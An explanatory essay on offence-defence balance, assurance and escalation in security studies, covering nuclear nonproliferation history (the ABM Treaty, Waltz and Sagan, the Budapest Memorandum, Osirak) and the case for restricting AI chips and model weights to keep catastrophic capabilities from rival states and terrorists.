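# Offence-defence balance and assurance in arguments about the spread of advanced AI

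## What offence-defence balance, assurance and escalation mean

The offence-defence balance, assurance and escalation are concepts from the study of international security. Scholars developed them to think about armies, navies and nuclear weapons, and researchers and officials now apply them to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All three bear on the decision a government faces when it has a technology that could do great harm and others are close to getting it. The spread of such a technology to states, groups or individuals is called proliferation. The government can try to stop or slow it (nonproliferation), accept it and spend money on defences, or try to agree limits with its rivals.

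The offence-defence balance helps a government judge how much harm a technology's spread would do. If defenders can easily stop whatever attackers do with it, holding it back gains little. Assurance affects whether other states will accept limits, because a state that gives up a weapon wants to know that nobody will then take advantage of its restraint. Escalation is a risk of enforcing limits, because sabotage or an air strike that keeps a weapon out of a rival's hands may also start a war. A government can judge one of these correctly and still choose badly. For example, it may be right that a technology strongly favours attackers, but restricting it could be a mistake if the only way to do so is to bomb a nuclear-armed rival.

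### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offence-defence balance is the amount an attacker must spend to succeed divided by the amount the defender spends, for a given kind of attack and given parties. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. A high ratio therefore means that defence is strong, although some authors, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, invert the ratio.

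Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their ratio can vary with the size of the defender's deployment. Lynn-Jones's version assumes that if $3 million of attacking forces can defeat $1 million of defending forces, $6 million can defeat $2 million, which is not guaranteed.

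Both definitions concern the conquest of land. Later writers have applied the idea to cyberattacks and much else, and Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. A tool that makes it easier to break into a hospital's computers may not make it any easier to seize a province. Whether AI "favours offence" therefore depends on the attack, the attacker and the defender.

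Putting a number on the ratio is hard. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined a way to measure it for conventional war. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training centre in California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any existing weapons at current prices, and the attacking commander would get increasing sums until the attack succeeded in, say, 70 or 90 per cent of runs. The ratio of the attacker's final sum to the defender's would be the balance for that year. He conceded that this would not settle much about real wars, because the exercise holds constant factors that often decide them, such as skill, organisation and overall power.

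Some theorists have responded by widening the definition. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera includes geography, military doctrine, domestic politics and diplomacy in the balance, along with technology. Critics reply that so broad a measure is nearly circular, because it amounts to how easy conquest is, and the theory then predicts war when conquest is easy. Lynn-Jones himself thought scholars should stop looking for "the" balance and accept that there are several. The narrow cost ratio is more useful for decisions about a particular technology, since one can at least ask how it changes each side's costs.

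### First strikes and total damage

People often confuse two other quantities with the cost ratio. One is the advantage of striking first. Jervis (1978) treated it as half of the balance in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the article behind most later work on the subject. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, and whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike or to wait. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed treating the advantage of moving first as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them.

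The distinction matters because the cost ratio mostly affects arms races, which run over years, while first-strike advantage mostly affects crises, which run over days. If two countries each keep their nuclear bombers on a few unprotected airfields, whichever attacks first might destroy the other's whole force on the ground. Each therefore has a reason to attack as soon as it fears the other will, whatever the bombers cost.

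The ratio also doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose that defenders stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts at some attack. The one that succeeds matters little if it only defaces a website. But if each success kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths per attempt, and a government might well restrict the technology behind the attack even though defenders stop almost every attempt.

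Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of highly destructive weapons that don't necessarily favour offence. They are the most destructive weapons in existence, yet Lynn-Jones reports that most proponents of offence-defence theory think they shifted the balance towards defence. These proponents assume that the attacker's objective is conquest. A state that overruns a country with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is likely to be destroyed, so even a weak state with this capability can hold off a strong one. If the objective is to destroy a city, the same weapons overwhelmingly favour the attacker. Which objective is the right one to consider depends on who has the weapon and what they want.

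### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Scholars care about the balance because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Jervis contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which alarms only burglars. A state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also acquires the means to raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Britain needed such a navy and regarded it as defensive, but to Germany before the First World War it was a threat to German colonies and commerce, whatever Britain intended.

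The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the cost ratio. At the 3:1 balance above, if a state adds $9 million of forces that could attack, its neighbour can offset them with $3 million. If the first state worries about those new forces, it needs only $1 million more. Each further reply costs a third of the one before, so the two states' combined spending on these additions never exceeds $13.5 million. At a balance of 1:3, the replies to the same $9 million would run to $27 million, then $81 million, with no natural end. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one Jervis describes. Where defence has the advantage, each response is smaller than the increase that prompted it, and the race settles down.

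The dilemma also depends on distinguishability, which is whether an outsider can tell weapons or programmes meant for attack from those meant for defence. Jervis's best example is the submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Such submarines are of little use for finding the other side's missile submarines, which requires anti-submarine weapons. If both countries rely on missile submarines, each can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate, and either can show restraint by forgoing anti-submarine weapons. Countries can't show restraint in this way with land-based missiles, because the same missile can retaliate against a city or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike.

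Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds. His predictions are mainly about satisfied states, which would be content to keep what they have.

| World | Arms races | War | Jervis's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage; postures look alike | Likely, since satisfied states buy the same arms as aggressors | Crises readily turn into wars, because striking first pays | Europe before 1914 comes close |
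| Defence has the advantage; postures look alike | Avoidable if states have modest security needs | Less likely; states can respond slowly and with restraint | Most periods of history |
| Offence has the advantage; postures differ | Avoidable if the advantage is small; states can buy defensive arms and watch for offensive ones | Aggression is possible, though with warning; a large advantage may lead even a satisfied state to attack | Hypothetical: both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt them well |
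| Defence has the advantage; postures differ | Little reason for one | Least likely; aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy | Europe before 1914, had leaders understood their weapons |

Europe before 1914 appears twice in the table. The generals remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that attack would win, but trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. According to Jervis, the generals' beliefs, rather than the weapons, produced the arms races and the rush to mobilise. After 1918 Britain and France expected defence to dominate and kept a relaxed posture. This would have worked well against a Germany satisfied with the status quo, but Hitler's Germany wanted to change it and looked for ways around the stalemate.

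Both variables are open to serious doubt. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed, and Lynn-Jones could offer few clear examples of offensive equipment beyond bridging gear, which armies mainly need for crossing rivers in enemy territory. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a deeper disagreement. Some theorists think a state can infer a rival's intentions from its military posture, while others call this a doomed hope because aggressors have strong incentives to mislead. The nuclear age also provides mixed evidence for the theory. The superpowers never fought each other directly, as the theory predicts, but they ran a vigorous arms race that should have been pointless when defence was so strong.

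### Four kinds of assurance

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, tried to clarify the term "assurance", which officials and scholars had used loosely. In his general sense, an assurance is an attempt to convince another state that one will not harm its security, or will not let others harm it. He identified four uses of the idea.

Coercive assurance is the promise, contained in a threat, that a party who complies will not be punished. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who also believes he won't be shot if he stops. A state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. Knopf treats this as a matter of logic, and he knew of no study that had counted how many threats failed because they lacked such a promise. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project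 unless the rival slows down is also promising, explicitly or not, that it won't sabotage the project if the rival does.

Commitments to allies are a separate kind of assurance. The US defence review of 2001 listed assuring allies as a goal alongside deterring enemies. Allies tend to fear both that their partner will abandon them and that it will drag them into its own wars. Knopf observes that American policy in those years dealt in practice only with the fear of abandonment, and France and Germany led the opposition when the United States prepared to invade Iraq.

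Reassurance means efforts to convince a rival that one has no aggressive intentions. It may calm a state that arms out of fear, but a greedy one may see it as weakness. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to find out which kind of rival a state faces. One side announces a modest concession, carries it out and invites a reply. If the other side exploits the concession, the first retaliates and then tries again. Andrew Kydd later used game theory to work out what kind of gesture should convince a rival. The sender must give up more than an expansionist state would, but not so much that it is left open to attack. A study by Evan Montgomery found that reassurance failed in two of three cases, and he blamed the rarity of weapons that clearly serve only defence. Knopf thinks this view is too narrow, because gestures can also work by changing how a rival sees its enemy.

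Two kinds of security assurance are tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack a state that gives up the weapon, and in the nuclear case a promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against it. A positive assurance is a promise to help such a state if someone else attacks or threatens it. The nuclear powers refused to write either into the treaty and have usually attached conditions to the promises they made outside it. Three statistical studies that Knopf reviews provide some evidence that positive assurances help. They found that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed ally makes a state less likely to seek the bomb, but in each study the effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Knopf found almost no research on negative assurances.

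AI engineers use "assurance" differently, to mean evidence that a system is safe, such as test results or an outside audit. Even excellent evidence that a model behaves as intended would do nothing to convince a foreign government that the model's owner will not use it against that government.

### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND Corporation study (Morgan et al., 2008), adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate by crossing a line that only its opponent sees.

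Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, a state raises the stakes on purpose to win, avoid losing or send a warning. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not realise that the other side will see the act as a step up. Accidental escalation results from mistakes, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or leaders lose control of their forces.

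A state might plant software in a rival's data centre only to watch what the rival is training. If the rival finds the software, mistakes it for preparation for sabotage and retaliates, the escalation is inadvertent. If a fault in the software shuts down a power station, the escalation is accidental. If the state uses the software to wreck the training run, the escalation is deliberate. Wrecking the run would also be a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

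Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation. They trust visible defences more than threats of punishment, because an enemy that cares more about the outcome will tolerate more pain. The remedy for inadvertent escalation is to learn the other side's thresholds and be explicit about one's own. Training, clear rules and firm command make accidental escalation less likely but can't eliminate it.

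The essay *Wars Are Not Accidents*, published by the Center for International Studies at MIT, argues that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a strong objection to fears of purely accidental war, but a weaker one to fears of inadvertent escalation, where leaders may authorise every step and still misjudge how the other side will interpret it.

### AI terms and two kinds of spread

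A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers produce one by training, a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. A copy of the weights is enough to run the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Compute means the chips and computing operations used to train and run AI models. Restricting weights is different from restricting compute because weights are a file that a thief can copy in full, while advanced chips are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border.

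Spread to rival states and spread to terrorists or criminals are separate problems, and arguments that hold for one often fail for the other. A rival state has territory, leaders and something to lose, so threats and promises can both work on it. Morgan and colleagues explain that deterrence is much weaker against jihadist groups because it is difficult to make a threat of punishment credible against elusive people who reject the established order. Knopf confines his analysis of assurances to relations between states. A great power may also be able to train its own frontier model, whereas a small criminal group will usually depend on what others publish, sell or fail to protect. The security dilemma hardly arises with criminals, because states are not concerned about making them feel less safe.

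The two problems overlap. Knopf notes that the more countries obtain nuclear weapons, the more chances terrorists have to get one. Similarly, stolen or published model weights could reach both a rival army and a criminal gang. A single policy can affect both problems. A ban on chip exports that a government defends as a measure against terrorism will also slow a rival state's AI programme, and the rival will judge the ban by that effect.

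## How these ideas shaped decisions about the spread of nuclear weapons

Governments have had to apply these ideas to nuclear weapons since 1945, almost always with other governments in mind. During the Cold War, many of them learned to think about defence in a way that at first seems backwards.

### Mutual vulnerability and the ABM Treaty

Once the United States and the Soviet Union had many nuclear missiles, neither could protect its cities. A defence that stops 95 of 100 warheads still lets five through, and each can wreck a city. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz estimated that a few hundred warheads could destroy either country as a viable society, whatever defensive measures it took.

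Fear of retaliation by the other side's second-strike forces protected the cities. Waltz called this deterrence and distinguished it from defence, because a purely deterrent force can punish an attack but can't stop one. When both sides have such a force, neither gains by striking first, and neither needs to match the other's arsenal. When Waltz wrote, the United States had about 10,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000, and he thought the difference was irrelevant.

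Missile defence could upset mutual deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds 100 interceptors that always hit. If the enemy launched all 1,000 warheads, 900 would still get through. But if the side with interceptors struck first and destroyed 900 of the enemy's warheads on the ground, it could stop the 100 that remained. The interceptors are therefore most useful to a side that attacks first. A rival that sees them being built has reason to build more missiles, or to prepare to fire them at the first warning. Many theorists concluded that defending cities against missiles was dangerous and that mutual vulnerability was stabilising.

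The two governments wrote this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each agreed not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles and to limit itself to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States soon closed its own in North Dakota. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller hostile states.

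The treaty removed one reason for the arms race and let each side count on its ability to retaliate, but the race continued, and both sides went on adding warheads to their missiles for years. Like other threats of punishment, mutual vulnerability offers little protection against a terrorist group with a stolen bomb.

### Waltz and Sagan on further spread

If mutual vulnerability kept the superpowers from fighting, it might do the same for other rivals. Waltz argued that it would, and that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was more to be welcomed than feared.

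He reasoned that leaders start wars when they hope to win with bearable losses. In 1914, Germany and France both hoped for victory, even though they thought their forces were evenly matched. Nuclear weapons make that hope hard to sustain, because a leader does not need to know whether an attack would lead to the loss of two cities or ten to see that the losses would be too great.

Waltz thought a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack. An attacker would have to know how many warheads the victim had, where they all were, and that nobody would move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not promise to destroy them all. A poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and its enemies would not know which were real. Its rulers needn't be wise or even especially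 rational, as long as they were unwilling to take catastrophic risks. But Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, because rapid change unsettles states. He also accepted that nuclear threats protect a homeland much better than disputed land.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book that set out both men's views, Scott Sagan objected that this theory treats a state as a single careful person. In practice, military organisations hold the weapons, and they have their own habits and interests. He listed three requirements for stable deterrence and argued that such organisations threaten each of them.

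The first is that nobody attacks while a rival is still building its arsenal. Sagan showed that senior American officers favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union well after civilian leaders had ruled it out. In 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome only if war came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. President Eisenhower was not persuaded. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disease from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

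Both sides must also have forces that can survive a first strike. In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that the Soviet Union could easily hit. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation appealed to its superiors. The US Navy's leaders resisted the missile submarine, which later became the most secure part of the American arsenal. The Soviet navy had such submarines too, but it sent unencrypted messages about their patrols through an undersea cable. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there, and an American crew found the cable and tapped it.

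Sagan's last requirement is that nobody fires a weapon by accident or without authority. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officers in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own. In California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles and then fired a tenth across the Pacific in a scheduled test, apparently without considering how Moscow might interpret the launch. On 28 October the air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape.

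Waltz's argument depends on whoever controls the weapons fearing the loss of cities, attackers never being sure of destroying every warhead, and accidents staying rare and contained. Sagan's argument depends on military habits affecting what states do, and he expects these habits to matter more in new nuclear states with weaker civilian control.

China tested a bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, had no confident second-strike capability until the early 1980s, which is the failure he predicted. Yet nobody attacked China in those years, which fits Waltz's view that doubt alone deters. Sagan also shows that American officers wanted preventive war, but their civilian superiors overruled them. He replies that the United States is a hard test for his theory because civilian control there is unusually strong. His best example of officers getting their way is Pakistan's military-led government,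 which attacked India in 1965 before an expected Indian build-up was complete, but neither country had nuclear weapons then.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence for Waltz's view than it seems. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years would have been 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent but hardly any evidence against 1 per cent, a risk that most governments would still find intolerable. The blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) called the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time, while Sagan has to be right only once.

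### The treaty bargain

In practice the superpowers preferred to limit the spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Non-nuclear members also reassure one another, because a state that can see that its neighbour isn't building a bomb has less reason to build its own.

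The civilian part of the bargain creates a problem of distinguishability, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors and exporters therefore concentrate on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but producing the material usually takes large buildings or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors check declared sites with seals, cameras and operating records, and aim for about a 90 per cent chance of catching a significant diversion. They largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and the agency then sought wider access in countries willing to grant it.

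Supplier controls back up the inspections. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on lists of goods that they would sell only under safeguards. Governments have not always put these rules first. Waltz notes that in 1980 President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India because he wanted its help against Soviet expansion, even though India refused inspections at some of its facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

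### Security assurances and the Budapest Memorandum

A state that gives up the bomb still has to worry about states that keep it. According to Knopf, allies of the United States with nuclear-armed neighbours tend to want positive assurances, which are promises of help. Non-aligned states without such neighbours care more about negative assurances, which are promises by a nuclear state not to threaten or attack them. The two can conflict, because a government that protects its allies with nuclear threats needs a large arsenal and a visible readiness to use it, which makes its promises not to threaten others less convincing.

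When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, though Moscow kept control of their launch. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They promised little help beyond seeking action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

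Russia broke a negative assurance. The memorandum set no penalty for doing so, and it did not oblige the other signatories to fight or even to send weapons. A state should not rely on such a promise from a stronger neighbour that may later want its territory.

Ukraine might not have been able to keep a working deterrent. It would have had to take control of the warheads and then maintain or replace them, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. In the meantime, it would have been exposed to the kind of preventive attack that worried Sagan. Ukraine also had no defence treaty, so its case can't show whether such treaties work. It is hard to tell whether the Budapest Memorandum restrained Russia at all during the 20 years before 2014.

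### Attacking a programme before it succeeds

Governments that doubt both treaties and promises have sometimes considered force. In the early 1960s American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme. Sagan reports that the Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. Senior State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb, and they thought an unprovoked attack would harm America's reputation. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations approached Moscow, hoping it would join in or at least not interfere. Moscow refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation strongly influenced the American decision not to strike.

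By 1969, five years after China's first test, the Soviet Union and the United States had switched roles. Soviet forces rehearsed bombing runs on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites that year, but the Politburo did not approve an attack. Sagan partly credits the United States, which put its nuclear forces on alert. Both times, a third power's attitude made attacking riskier.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Waltz, writing that year, judged that the strike had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. His general argument for expecting this was that an attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country unless it destroys the country's whole potential for nuclear work.

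Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later and that the reactor might have given it plutonium. Critics answer that Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and that inspectors did not grasp the scale of this work until after the 1991 Gulf War. Both can be right, because the strike could have closed one route and pushed Iraq to try harder on another. The strike did not end Iraq's effort, and the work that followed was harder to detect. It remains unclear how far Iraq would have got with a reactor that inspectors and French technicians could watch.

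### Why only nine states have the weapon

Waltz expected ten, twelve or even eighteen nuclear-armed states someday, but there are now nine. South Africa built weapons and gave them up, and more than a dozen other states began programmes with a military side and stopped. Possible explanations are that suppliers denied states the means, that allies protected them, or that most states never had much reason to want the bomb.

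In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) combine these explanations, arguing that a state builds the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing when the gain in security exceeds the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity when its enemies would find a preventive attack worse than living with its bomb. Conventional military strength reduces a state's need for nuclear weapons but increases its opportunity to build them, because a strong state is harder to attack.

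An ally can also make a state either less or more likely to get the bomb. A reliable ally removes the reason to build it. An ally that deters attack but doesn't fully cover the state's interests leaves that reason in place and makes a preventive strike riskier. Debs and Monteiro therefore find two paths to the bomb for a state under serious threat. Either the state is strong compared with its enemies, or it has an ally it doesn't quite trust. They place China on the second path, which fits Moscow's part in the American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. They know of no weak state that has got the bomb without a powerful protector.

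The theory also predicts how a protector can stop an ally's nuclear programme. A threat to withdraw protection should work on a weak ally, such as Taiwan, which could not finish a bomb alone. A stronger ally could go ahead anyway, so its protector has to offer it more, such as troops stationed there.

Denial, or cutting off a state's nuclear supplies, matters less on this account. Several states got the bomb despite determined efforts to cut off their supplies, and others received a great deal of help and never built one. Delaying a programme is still valuable even if it doesn't stop it, because delay lengthens the period in which enemies can strike and gives the threat that prompted it time to fade.

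The evidence on allies is harder to interpret. Etel Solingen, whose work Knopf reviews, points out that Britain and France sought the bomb although they had a nuclear ally, while Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes without one. Maria Rost Rublee adds that some states strengthened an alliance only after they had renounced the weapon, so the alliance can't have caused the decision. Debs and Monteiro can answer that Britain and France doubted the United States, as Waltz also says. But doubt about an ally is much easier to identify once a state has built a bomb, which makes this part of the theory difficult to refute. Only ten states have succeeded in building nuclear weapons, so no theory can be tested very severely.

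Scholars also disagree about why states seek nuclear weapons. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, challenged the usual focus on security. According to a summary in South Asian Voices, he argued that leaders may also want the bomb for domestic political reasons or as a symbol of a modern state. Debs and Monteiro reply that no state has acquired the bomb without feeling seriously threatened, whatever else its leaders wanted.

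Lack of motive probably explains the largest number of cases, since about 170 countries never began a weapons programme. Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984 said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Protection by allies and fear of attack matter most for the smaller group of countries that started programmes and then stopped. Export controls and inspections mainly gave those other influences time to work. They did the least by themselves, which is a reason for governments not to copy them alone.

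### How AI could change concealment and detection

All of this depends on outsiders noticing a nuclear programme before it succeeds. Allison and Herzog ask what happens if AI makes programmes easier to hide. A model that supplies expert knowledge could let a state use fewer specialists, and combined with 3D printing it could reduce the need for conspicuous factories and imports. AI can also help outsiders search satellite images and spot suspicious trade.

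The model represents the contest with two index numbers, one for the ability to conceal a secret nuclear programme and one for the ability to detect it. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the gap is −30. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect advice can't remove the physical work of making fissile material. Detection rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme is close to 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the two numbers are equal, and never less than 10 per cent.

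The model's assumed rate is 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. The chance of detection falls steeply once concealment is ahead of detection, so the result depends almost entirely on how long concealment stays ahead. During that time about 90 per cent of attempts go undetected, so each year adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts. If AI progress is slow, concealment moves ahead after 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years add about 0.17 undetected attempts, giving a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

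Allison and Herzog repeat the calculation for faster AI progress and for a large, early investment in detection, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. They also consider the case where more states try because concealment has a big lead, at up to four times the original rate. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| AI progress (initial doubling time of concealment tools) | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large early investment | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large investment, more states tempted |
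|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (3 years) | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive (about 2 years) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The investment in new equipment almost removes the risk if AI progress is slow but hardly affects it if progress is very fast. In the fastest case, it would delay the point at which concealment gains the advantage by roughly four months, from about 13 months to 17.

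Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and its percentages deserve little weight. The index points have no natural unit. The fastest case assumes that the ability to hide a nuclear programme doubles as quickly as some AI capabilities have, though it may improve much more slowly. The model also assumes that AI improves concealment steadily, while detection improves only when governments act. If inspectors and intelligence agencies adopted AI as quickly as a secret programme could, much of the gap between concealment and detection would disappear. Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic view, that states will struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before.

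The comparison between the rows is more informative than the individual figures. When concealment improves faster than detection, better sensors are no longer enough. In that case, Allison and Herzog recommend controls on exports and model weights, and efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons, including security assurances for the states most likely to want them.

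## The case for denying dangerous AI to terrorists and criminals

Governments could also use controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, makes the best-known argument for doing so. It proposes deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage their dangerous AI projects. For groups that threats can't deter, it proposes nonproliferation, which includes keeping chips and model weights out of their hands.

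### Limiting capabilities when threats fail

Deterrence works by influencing intentions, and Hendrycks and colleagues think some groups are too unpredictable to deter. States therefore have to limit what those groups can do.

The argument applies best to the few groups that want to kill as many people as possible and don't much care what happens to themselves afterwards. It applies less well to a ransomware gang, which wants money and whose members fear prison and wouldn't benefit from a pandemic.

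The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried to use biological weapons, apparently without killing anyone. In 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Fear of punishment did not stop the cult, but its own incompetence limited the damage. An AI model that gives expert advice might make up for some of that incompetence, though nobody knows how much, because the cult's failures were practical as well as scientific.

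AI models can now, in principle, give terrorists expert advice on biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that four leading developers disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. There is less evidence that terrorists are using models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations, but that falls far short of a biological attack.

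Hendrycks and colleagues' case can hold even if each attack is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups each attempt a catastrophic attack with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. To bring this below 5 per cent, defenders would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.5 per cent.

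Imperfect restrictions can be worth having because they can reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success. In the same example, cutting the attempts from ten to three lowers the overall risk to 14 per cent. Halving each group's chance of success lowers it to 22 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 7 per cent.

These sums assume the attempts are independent. If all ten groups relied on the same model and got the same bad advice, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be lower than 40 per cent. The chance would be higher if groups learned from failure and tried again.

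### Which technologies should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a technology has both peaceful and harmful uses, it should spread widely if it is defence-dominant but not if it is offence-dominant and potentially catastrophic. They do not want to restrict AI in general. Encryption is a plausible example of a defence-dominant technology, because encrypting a message takes little computing power and breaking the encryption takes a lot.

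The rule restricts a technology only if it favours attackers and the attacks would be catastrophic. AI that writes convincing scam emails may well favour attackers, but each scam does limited damage, so governments can leave scams to the police and the banks. The rule is less helpful when defenders stop almost every attack but a single success would be catastrophic.

Hendrycks and colleagues put AI-assisted biological weapons in the restricted class because an attack can be much faster than the response. An attacker needs to release a dangerous virus only once, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Giving everyone the same AI would speed up some of this work, but defenders would still have to run trials and build factories.

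Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed the same worry in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case. He also thought rigorous testing of models should settle whether biology favours attackers. Neither he nor Hendrycks and colleagues has measured the balance, and whether AI favours offence in biology remains disputed.

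Their reason for restricting attacks on infrastructure is different. A web browser can update itself overnight, so an AI that finds a flaw in it may help defenders as much as attackers. Power and water systems often have a long patch lag, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Some can't shut down for an update. Others run software whose maker has gone out of business, or can't update it because newer versions would not work with old programs they depend on. If everyone gets an AI that finds flaws, attackers can exploit them at once, while operators may need years to fix them.

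Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, made this concern much less hypothetical by exposing serious flaws in widely used software. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported that May that officials had warned criminals or terrorists could use the model to disrupt the financial system. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks on repairs and planned to reach smaller regional and community banks afterwards. A small water company is likely to wait longer for help than these banks.

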